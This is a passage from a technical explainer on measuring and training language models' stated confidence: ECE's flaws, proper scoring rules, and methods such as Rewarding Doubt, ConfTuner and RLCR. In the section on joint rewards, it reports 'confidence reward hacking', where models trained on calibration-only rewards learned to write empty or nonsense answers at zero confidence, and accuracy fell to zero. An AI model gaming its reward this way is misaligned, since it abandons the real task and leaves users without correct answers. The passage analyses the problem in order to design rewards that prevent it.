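ECE can change with the number of bins even when the model's answers and stated confidences stay the same. Suppose a model states 0.62 on 50 answers, of which 20 are right, and 0.68 on another 50, of which 45 are right. It is overconfident by 22 percentage points on the first 50 and underconfident by 22 points on the second. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.6 and 0.7, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.22.

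Merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within the larger bin. With a single bin, ECE is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. But bins can also be too narrow. If each contains only one answer, ECE becomes the mean absolute error, which favours overconfidence.

Small samples cause a related problem. Even a perfectly calibrated model usually won't get exactly 60% right in a bin of ten answers given with 60% confidence, and ECE counts the difference as error. These chance differences don't cancel across bins, so they push ECE upwards on average. If a perfectly calibrated model states confidences of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, ten times each, its expected ECE on those 100 answers is about 0.10. With 1,000 answers it is about 0.03, and with 10,000 it is about 0.01. An ECE of 0.10 that would suggest miscalibration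 in a large test might therefore be due to chance in a small one.

The Brier score has no bins, and a small sample makes it less precise but doesn't bias it. Splitting the score into calibration and resolution can introduce bias, because the split requires an accuracy for each group. The calibration term of 0.267 in the conjecture study, for instance, includes a band that contains a single problem, although the overconfidence in that study is far too large for chance to explain.

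An alternative is to smooth ECE. The usual bins have hard edges, so a change in stated confidence from 0.699 to 0.701 can move an answer into another bin and change the result abruptly. Smooth calibration error replaces the bins with weights that change gradually with the stated confidence:

smooth calibration error = the maximum over w of (1 / N) × Σ w(cᵢ)(yᵢ − cᵢ),

where w can be any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than c itself. Such a function can pick out a region where the model is overconfident, but it can't treat 0.699 and 0.701 very differently. This solves the problem of bin edges. It doesn't make the measure a good training target.

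### Why ECE is a poor training target

A reward for stated confidence should be highest, on average, when the model states the true probability. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) calls a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected score by reporting them, and ECE is not truthful by this definition.

Suppose model B knows its true chances of being right, which are 0.9 on 50 questions and 0.3 on the other 50. By luck, it gets 47 of the first 50 right and 13 of the rest. If it states its true chances, each group's accuracy is 4 points away from the stated number, and ECE is 0.04. If it states 0.6 on everything, ECE is 0, because 60 of its 100 answers are right. Averaged over all possible outcomes, stating the true chances gives an ECE of about 0.04, and always stating 0.6 gives about 0.03. The expected Brier scores are 0.15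 for the true chances and 0.24 for the constant. Lower is better, so the Brier score favors honesty here, and researchers use it as a reward.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves a general version of this result. Replacing a set of truthful probabilities with their average never worsens ECE, whatever the outcomes. The proof also covers binned ECE, smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from a perfectly calibrated set.

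The incentive to misstate confidence can be larger when forecasts come one after another, because a forecaster who has seen the earlier results can adjust later numbers to offset earlier errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* gives an example in which error is measured by the distance from calibration. Over T forecasts, the honest forecaster's total error grows at least in proportion to √T, while another strategy keeps the total to a power of log T. The honest forecaster's average error per forecast can still shrink towards zero, so the disadvantage of honesty matters less in a long series than in a short one.

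Basing a calibration measure on proper scoring rules doesn't guarantee that it rewards honesty. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, stating the true probability gives the best expected score. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) discusses U-calibration, which takes the worst result over all proper scoring rules. Honesty is optimal for each fixed rule, but not when the worst rule is selected after the outcomes are known.

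Researchers have designed measures that avoid the problem, at least approximately. The subsampled smooth calibration error, from *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, computes smooth calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) distinguishes exact truthfulness, where no strategy can score better than honest forecasting whatever process generates the outcomes, from approximate versions, which limit how much better another strategy can score. This work is theoretical, concerns forecasters who know the true probabilities, and provides no evidence about how a language model would behave if trained on these measures.

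ECE's failure to distinguish model A from model B is probably the more serious defect for training a language model. The incentive to average fades as the number of answers grows, but A and B would both still have an ECE of 0 with unlimited data, so rewarding low ECE would give a model no incentive to learn which of its answers are doubtful. ECE is also calculated over a whole set of answers. To reward each output separately, a developer would have to calculate it on one answer, where it is again the absolute error.

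Calibration measures also don't measure whether the answers are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could get every answer wrong, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. A model that got every answer right with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%. The Brier score has the same weakness, which is why CALIBER also rewards correct answers.

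### Calibration within groups of questions

Suppose model A answered 50 history questions, getting 45 right, and 50 arithmetic questions, getting 15 right. Its constant confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but it is 30 points too low for history and 30 points too high for arithmetic. For someone who uses the model only for arithmetic, it is overconfident, regardless of its published ECE.

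Models can be overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models and a human. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. On questions the benchmark classes as unknowable, models tended to state 25%, treating the answer as a guess among four options, although they were right far more often than that. One model was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. In a test that contains both kinds, how much the two errors offset each other in the average depends on the mix of questions and on whether the stated confidences fall in the same bins.

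On the same benchmark, five of the fifteen models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The human tester was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105, placing among the top three. Always stating 70.5% would have given the tester a score of 0.208, so the tester could tell which answers were doubtful.

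The natural remedy is to measure calibration separately for each group that matters, such as each subject, language or level of difficulty. Multicalibration is stricter and requires confidence to be calibrated within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Each division leaves fewer answers per group, however, and ECE measured on small samples is too high even for a perfectly calibrated model. An evaluator therefore has to choose the groups in advance and collect enough questions for each. Calibration within groups also requires some discrimination. To be calibrated on both history and arithmetic, model A would have to state 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, as model B does.

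### Calibration errors of frontier models

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a public set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), prompts each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reports root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This metric squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. If half of a model's answers have a gap of 0.1 and half a gap of 0.5, ECE is 0.30 and RMS calibration error is 0.36.

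Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article gives these results from Scale AI as of 1 May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.44 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.32 | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.56 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.20 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.37 | 67 |

When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared, calibration errors were typically above 80%, with accuracy below 10%. On 7 August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's page for the exam had a calibration error of 50% and an accuracy of 25.32%. By late September 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam had a calibration error of 39% and an accuracy of 54.80%. The leaderboard listed no calibration error for the newly added Sonnet 5.5, which had an accuracy of 46.12%.

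The fall in calibration error doesn't show that models have become better at recognising their mistakes. As on HotpotQA, an overconfident model's calibration error shrinks when its accuracy rises, even if its stated confidence stays the same. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the leading model's accuracy rose by 29 points but its calibration error fell by only 11, so the later leader probably states higher confidence than the earlier one did.

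Differences in accuracy don't fully explain differences in calibration error. The second entry in September 2026 had an accuracy of 46.50%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but its calibration error was 20%, compared with Gemini's 51%. A model can evidently have good accuracy on very hard questions and be much better calibrated than most leading models.

The exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. It includes only questions that several frontier models had failed. Even a model with perfect calibration on all questions would look overconfident on a set chosen from its failures, and the selection also affects later models to some extent if they make similar mistakes. Errors in the answer key add to the problem because confident correct answers are then marked wrong. According to Wikipedia, a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation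 FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partially replicated the finding.

Models appear better calibrated on other tests, though they still differ widely. *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports three sets of results for stated confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.025, 0.059 and 0.075, Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.076, 0.222 and 0.159, and Qwen3.5 397B had 0.087, 0.256 and 0.316. The best-calibrated model was not always the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the third set, Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.670, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.748.

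Some recent models hardly vary their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on question answering and found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its average confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated in the test's clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

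The Center for AI Safety treats this kind of overconfidence as a safety issue. One of the six tests in the risk index it uses to rank frontier models measures miscalibration on *Humanity's Last Exam*, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Other tests check whether models resist jailbreaking and whether they help with dangerous biology questions.

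## Scoring rules that reward a truthful number

Suppose a model has already answered a question and only has to state its confidence. The answer has a probability p of being correct, and nothing the model writes now can change that. With f(c) and g(c) again standing for the rewards of a right and a wrong answer given with confidence c, the expected reward is

E(c, p) = p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c).

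A reward encourages truthful confidence if, for every p, this expectation is highest at c = p. The simplest reward one might try fails. It adds c if the answer is right and subtracts c if it is wrong, so that high confidence pays off on right answers and hurts on wrong ones. Its expected value is

p × c − (1 − p) × c = (2p − 1)c,

which is a straight line in c. If p is 0.7, the line slopes upwards, and the model does best by stating 1. If p is 0.4, it slopes downwards, and the model does best by stating 0. A model that maximized this reward would state 100% for an answer with a 51% chance of being right and 0% for one with a 49% chance. Mean absolute error has the same fault, since its negation differs from this reward only by a constant for right answers. SaySelf's developers also tested a linear reward in training.

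### The quadratic rule

To get a best report between 0 and 1, the expected reward has to curve. The negated Brier score does this with f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². Glenn Brier published the score in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. Its expected value is

E(c, p) = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²
= −p + 2pc − pc² − c² + pc²
= −c² + 2pc − p.

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

E(c, p) = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

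The first term is 0 when c = p and negative otherwise, so the truthful number gives the highest expected score, and any other number lowers it by exactly (c − p)². The second term is the loss due to uncertainty, which is the same whatever confidence the model states.

A small misreport barely lowers the average score. If p is 0.7, stating 0.75 instead of 0.7 lowers it by 0.0025. The score varies far more from one answer to the next, since a model that states 0.7 gets −0.09 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. Training therefore needs many examples before the advantage of 0.7 over 0.75 stands out from the noise.

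### The logarithmic and spherical rules

The logarithmic rule uses f(c) = ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c). The expected reward is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), and its slope in c is

p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (p − c) / (c(1 − c)).

The slope is positive below p and negative above it, so the truthful number is again the only best report. Misreporting costs

p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)),

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It grows without limit as c approaches 1, unless the answer is certain to be right, and as c approaches 0, unless it is certain to be wrong.

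A third standard choice is the spherical rule, with f(c) = c/r and g(c) = (1 − c)/r, where r = √(c² + (1 − c)²). Dividing by r scales the vector (c, 1 − c) to length 1. The expected reward is the dot product of this scaled vector with (p, 1 − p), so it is highest when the two point in the same direction, which happens only when c = p.

The table shows how much expected reward a model loses under each rule by misreporting when the true probability is 0.9. A developer can multiply any of these rewards by a positive constant, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

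| Stated confidence | Quadratic cost | Logarithmic cost | Spherical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0100 | 0.037 | 0.0082 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0081 | 0.144 | 0.0046 |
| 0.999 | 0.0098 | 0.367 | 0.0054 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | unlimited | 0.0055 |

All three rules make 0.9 the best report, but they penalize errors differently. The quadratic rule penalizes 0.8 and 1 equally, while the spherical rule penalizes 0.8 slightly more. The logarithmic rule penalizes claiming certainty more than any other error, because one wrong answer at 100% confidence earns a reward of minus infinity. This is attractive if the developer mainly wants to prevent false certainty, but it is awkward for a training algorithm, which needs finite rewards.

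### The condition that all these rules meet

If c = p is the best report for every p, the slope of the expected reward has to be zero there:

p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0.

Rearranging, and writing c for p, gives

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c).

Here h(c) is the value that the two fractions share. Substituting it into the slope of the expected reward gives (c − p) × h(c). If h(c) is negative everywhere, this slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the expected reward rises until c reaches p and then falls. For smooth rewards, the truthful number is therefore the only best report whenever the two fractions are equal and negative at every c.

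Under this condition, when a model raises its stated confidence c slightly, the score it loses if the answer is wrong must be c/(1 − c) times the score it gains if the answer is right. The loss must equal the gain at 50% confidence, be four times the gain at 80%, and be 99 times the gain at 99%. A model that states 80% therefore gains on average by going higher only if its true chance of being right is above 80%.

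The linear reward fails because its loss and gain are always equal, which is the correct ratio only at 50%. The correctness-only reward has h(c) = 0, so the stated number doesn't affect the reward. The quadratic rule has h(c) = −2 everywhere, so it penalizes an error of a given size equally across the scale. For the logarithmic rule, h(c) is −1/(c(1 − c)), which becomes extremely large in magnitude near 0 and 1. For the spherical rule, it is −1/r³, which is largest in magnitude in the middle. A developer can choose h(c) to penalize errors more heavily in the part of the scale that matters most to them.

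Tan and colleagues show how to build such rewards out of bets. A bet with threshold t pays 1 if the answer is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, so it is worth taking only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t. If p is 0.7, the bet at a threshold of 0.6 is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 on average, and the bet at 0.8 is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. Stating a confidence of c means taking every bet with a threshold below c and declining the rest. The developer chooses the stake at each threshold. With a stake of 2(1 − t), the bets add up to 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the quadratic rule plus a constant 1 for being right.

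These results are much older than language models. Tan and colleagues trace a version of the condition to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, which Schervish later generalized. The link to bets goes back at least to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), which compared forecasters in a way that covers both proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the first general characterization for finite sets of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery with the complete one.

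Savage's 1971 version is easiest to see on a graph of G(p) = E(p, p), the expected reward of an honest report, against p. The expected reward of reporting a fixed number c is a straight line in p that touches this curve at p = c. Honest reporting is best if none of these lines rises above the curve, which means that the curve bends upwards and the lines are its tangents. The expected reward lost by misreporting is the gap between the curve and the tangent. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) proves this for forecasts of any kind, not just of two outcomes. For a right-or-wrong answer, the bend of the curve at c is −h(c), so this requirement is equivalent to the one on the exchange rate.

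Under the quadratic rule, stating 0.99 when the truth is 0.9 adds the same expected penalty as stating 0.9 when the truth is 0.99, but under the logarithmic rule the two penalties differ. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Savage showed that if the added penalty is the same in both directions, it must be proportional to (c − p)², where c is the stated confidence and p is the true probability.

A proper scoring rule stays proper when the whole reward is multiplied by a positive constant. While the answer is fixed, it also stays proper when any amount that doesn't depend on the stated number is added. Comparing the score with a benchmark can make it improper. Weather forecasters use skill scores, which express a forecaster's average improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying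 rule is proper, though Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

### Rewarding Doubt: a logarithmic reward for the number alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on the logarithmic rule. The model first writes its answer, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The training algorithm, PPO, treats the question and answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence tokens. The prompt asks only for an answer and a number, so the model doesn't reason before stating the number.

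To avoid infinite penalties, Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 before taking the logarithm. The formula in their appendix would still give an infinite penalty for a wrong answer at full confidence, which looks like a mistake. They argue that clipping has little effect because it only stops the model from distinguishing between confidences within 0.001 of either end. On their scale, the only scores in those ranges are 0 and 10.

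Clipping matters more for what a 10 means. Without clipping, a 10 would be the best report only for an answer that is certain to be right. Clipping makes a 10 count as 99.9%, so the model does better by stating 10 than 9 if p is above about 0.978. This threshold is higher than 0.95, the midpoint between 0.9 and 1, because the penalty is steep near the end of the scale. Moving from 9 to 10 loses about 44 times as much on a wrong answer as it gains on a right one, so the model needs odds of at least about 44 to 1. A 10 from a perfectly trained model therefore means a probability of at least about 97.8%.

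Any scale with a limited set of numbers requires some rounding. Tan and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper rule of the kind described above, the best available number is always one of the two on either side of p. It is the nearer one under the quadratic rule, but can be the farther one under the logarithmic rule. For example, if an answer has a 96% chance of being right, the best number on the 0-to-10 scale under the logarithmic rule is 9, even though 10 is nearer.

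Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained five open models on TriviaQA. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with an accepted answer was high enough. The table compares each model's stated confidence on TriviaQA before and after training.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 | 66.6% → 65.0% |
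| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 | 41.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 | 52.4% → 52.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

The AUROC figures are more impressive, because a model can also get a low ECE by always stating the same confidence. These models learned to state different confidences for likely right and likely wrong answers. On Llama 3 8B, the single stated number also did better on both measures than self-consistency over ten samples, which had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821.

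The two Llama models came close to perfect calibration, but the other three did not. The optimal policy under the reward has almost no calibration error for any model, so the gap must come from the models or the training procedure, not from the scoring rule. A probe on the hidden state, trained on the same kind of data, had a lower ECE than the stated number on all five models, though usually a lower AUROC too. This comparison is slightly inexact because the probe scored answers that the models gave to a different prompt.

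The benefit was uneven on new kinds of questions. After training on TriviaQA alone, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but went from 0.282 to 0.293 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. AUROC rose to 0.665 on MedQA and 0.639 on CommonsenseQA, still well below the 0.859 on TriviaQA. The probe did worse than the trained model on both sets, so writing the number may have helped the skill carry over.

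The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B to give a separate confidence for each answer on QAMPARI, whose questions have several right answers. ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082, though another table in the paper lists 0.106 for what seems to be the same test. The version trained only on TriviaQA reached 0.178, still far better than the original model.

### ConfTuner: a quadratic loss over every possible number

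Reinforcement learning tries one number at a time. The model states an 8, receives a reward for the 8, and learns about a 7 only when it happens to state one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, avoid this with supervised training. At the point where the model will write its confidence, Li and colleagues take its probabilities for the tokens that stand for confidence levels, rescale them to add up to 1, and calculate

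loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/N)².

Here qᵢ is the probability of writing level i, N is the highest level, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it sampled its number many times. Training lowers this loss directly, so one graded answer adjusts the probabilities of all the levels.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to p. The expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses for each level, so no mixture can have a lower expected loss than the best single level. For a single level i/N, the expected loss is (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest for the level nearest to p.

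The result rules out stating numbers that match p only on average. Suppose p is 0.7, and the model writes "100" with probability 0.7 and "0" with probability 0.3. Its numbers average 70, but no reader sees that average, and the expected loss is 0.42, twice the 0.21 for always writing "70". Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with "100" as the target after a right answer and "0" after a wrong one, would teach the model this mixture, because it trains the model to reproduce how often each target occurs.

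The loss requires each level to be a single token. Li and colleagues used levels from 0 to 100 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0 to 9 for Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, probably because some tokenizers split numbers into digits. They trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each, which took four minutes on four GPUs. Each *Rewarding Doubt* run took seven days on one GPU. The table gives results on HotpotQA before and after training, and the average ECE over HotpotQA and four datasets not used in training.

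| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Average ECE, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 36.2% → 33.2% | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 29.0% → 28.6% | 0.378 → 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 31.6% → 30.4% | 0.439 → 0.188 |

ConfTuner had a lower ECE on HotpotQA than SaySelf for all three models. With Llama 3.1 8B, SaySelf's ECE was 0.336. ConfTuner also needed far less data than SaySelf, which sampled each of its 90,000 training questions 100 times.

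Qwen remained poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.421 on HotpotQA, even after training on that dataset with a loss whose minimum is the truthful number. The coarse scale can't be the cause, because its levels from 0 to 9 stand for probabilities one ninth apart, so rounding can move a truthful number by at most 0.056. When Li and colleagues switched Llama from 101 levels to 10, its ECE rose only from 0.041 to 0.061. They acknowledge that a proper scoring rule alone doesn't guarantee calibration, which also depends on the data, the model and the course of the optimization.

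In the successful Llama run, Li and colleagues added a standard fine-tuning loss to keep the model's writing close to the original model's. When trained on the Brier loss alone, the model sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself, and its ECE was 0.072. The choice of training questions affected calibration more. A version trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had an ECE of 0.231 on HotpotQA, against 0.041 for the version trained on HotpotQA. The GSM8K version did better on GSM8K, with 0.075 against 0.128.

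Accuracy also changed, although the Brier loss scores only the stated confidence. It fell on HotpotQA for all three models, and it fell by 3 to 6 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The same weights produce the answer and the confidence, so training the confidence can change later answers even if the answer is fixed in every training example. Training could have affected the *Rewarding Doubt* models' answers in the same way, but their accuracy on TriviaQA mostly held steady.

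### What the argument for truthfulness assumes

The proof that a truthful number earns the most is short and certain, but it rests on three premises.

One premise is that the reporter maximizes its expected reward. A reporter with another goal may do better by misreporting, even under a proper rule. Suppose that p is 0.7 and that a reporter under the quadratic rule only wants to score above −0.05 on this one answer. Stating 0.7 earns −0.09 at best, so the reporter does better to state 0.8, which earns −0.04 if the answer is right. People in forecasting contests can face a similar temptation, because only the top score wins the prize. A language model in training has no such goal, but it may still fail to maximize its expected reward. The proof identifies the best policy, and an algorithm that adjusts weights from a limited number of samples may not find it, as Qwen's results suggest.

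The argument also requires the grader to score the outcome correctly. A proper rule rewards stating the probability that the grader will mark the answer right, which is the true probability only if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The best number to state is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645. A grader based on word overlap, like the one used in *Rewarding Doubt*, will reject some right answers that are worded unusually and accept some wrong ones that share most of their words with the right answer. Even a perfectly trained model would then be slightly miscalibrated about whether its answers are correct.

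Finally, the stated number must not alter the outcome. A public forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that causes the failure. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who can influence the outcome would score better by making it as certain as possible, because the unavoidable penalty p(1 − p) disappears when p is 0 or 1. *Rewarding Doubt* meets this condition within each example by fixing the answer before the model states a number. If the reward also shaped the answer, a model could get the top score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%.

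## Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

If training rewards the whole output and not just the stated confidence, the reward also affects which answers the model gives. The model can then score well by giving answers whose correctness is easy to predict. Consistently giving wrong answers with low stated confidence is an easier way to do this than consistently answering correctly.

Suppose the reward is 1 − 2(y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the negated Brier score, rescaled so that a perfect prediction earns 1. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states 0.6, it earns 0.68 when it is right and 0.28 when it is wrong, for an average of

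0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52.

If the model writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, it earns 1 every time. An honest attempt with probability p of being right earns 1 − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is below 1 unless p is 0 or 1. The model therefore earns more by writing nonsense whenever it has any doubt about the answer. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring outputs more likely.

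Damani and colleagues note that SaySelf, which uses a Brier-based reward with no term for correctness, is open to this kind of hacking. They tested such a reward on a model they had already trained to answer 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0 as it learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and ECE. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model on four datasets with either the Brier score or the logarithmic rule alone, and its accuracy never exceeded 0.03%.

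One remedy is to apply the calibration reward only to the text after the answer, as *Rewarding Doubt* does. When Damani and colleagues did this, accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, no better than if the model had stated 62% every time. The remedy probably did not cause the low AUROC, since the *Rewarding Doubt* models reached AUROCs of 0.86 or more on TriviaQA. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on correctness is a poor starting point, perhaps because its outputs have become less varied. The remedy also does not improve the answers, so the developer has to train for accuracy separately.

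### How RLCR makes an honest attempt pay

RLCR, which Damani and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, adds the correctness reward to the negated Brier score:

reward = y − (c − y)².

A right answer earns f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c², and a wrong one earns g(c) = −c². The expected reward is

E(c, p) = p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c²
= 2pc − c²
= p² − (c − p)².

A model that reports its confidence honestly earns p² on average, and reporting c instead of p lowers this by (c − p)², as under the Brier score alone. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0, so at p = 0.6 an honest attempt earns at least 0.36 more on average.

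Damani and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct. Among answers with truthful confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Both parts follow from the formula above, because an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of at most p², which rises with p. If a model has two candidate answers, one with a 50% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance, the expected reward is at most 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second, whatever confidence the model states.

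The bonus for being right has to be large enough. Damani and colleagues consider rewards of the form λy − S(c, y), where S is the penalty from a proper scoring rule and λ is the bonus. Such a reward favours the more accurate answer whenever

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

In words, the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong answer at the same confidence by at most λ. (One line of the printed proof has the wrong sign, but the condition is correct.) For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic rule, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

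With a bonus of 1 and the logarithmic rule, an honest attempt at p = 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while giving up earns 0. Damani and colleagues built a small task to test whether a model would learn to give up. The model sees up to five draws from a distribution over five options and has to predict the next draw, so even a good prediction is often wrong. It can instead answer −1, which is always wrong, with a confidence of 0. After 10,000 training examples, the model trained with the logarithmic rule answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was 0. The model trained with the Brier version kept making predictions, with an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02.

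### RLCR's results on the kinds of questions it trained on

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The model writes its reasoning, its answer, a rationale for its confidence and then the confidence, and it receives an additional reward for following this format. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. In the original dataset, each question has two paragraphs that contain the information needed to answer it. They kept both for a third of the training questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to work with incomplete evidence.

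Damani and colleagues trained a second model on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset. They chose problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved at most 70% of the time. They kept only problems with numerical answers, because grading errors can make training unstable.

The table compares RLCR with the original model, a model trained on correctness alone, and the correctness-trained model plus a separate classifier. The mathematics figures are averages over Big-Math and two other problem sets.

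| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness-only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The test questions all came with both key paragraphs, so they were presumably easier than the training questions. A model that had only learned to state its average training accuracy would have been underconfident on the test questions. Most of the calibration gain remained when Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the rationale.

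The gain in information about individual answers is smaller than the fall in ECE suggests. On HotpotQA, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.21, while always stating 62.1% confidence would have scored 0.235. In mathematics, RLCR scored 0.17, a constant confidence would have scored 0.198, and the classifier scored 0.15. RLCR's main advantage over a classifier on familiar questions is that it needs one model instead of two. Damani and colleagues closed the gap with the classifier in mathematics by adding a stage of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR. They fine-tuned the model on rationales that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 500 solutions, which raised AUROC to 0.78 and lowered ECE to 0.08.

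The result also depends on the model, even when the reward and the theorem stay the same. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, against 0.38 for correctness-only training. With Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.23 against 0.36, and RLCR's Brier score of 0.28 was worse than the 0.236 from always stating the model's accuracy.

Stated confidence can also help a model choose among its own answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and held a vote among them, weighting each answer by its stated confidence. This gave higher average accuracy across seven datasets than an unweighted majority vote.

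### The condition for a reward that cannot be hacked

RLCR gives the same bonus for a correct answer at every confidence level. Tan and colleagues let the bonus vary with confidence and ask which pairs of rewards f(c) and g(c) encourage both truthful confidence and the best possible answer.

As before, G(p) is the expected reward of an honest report:

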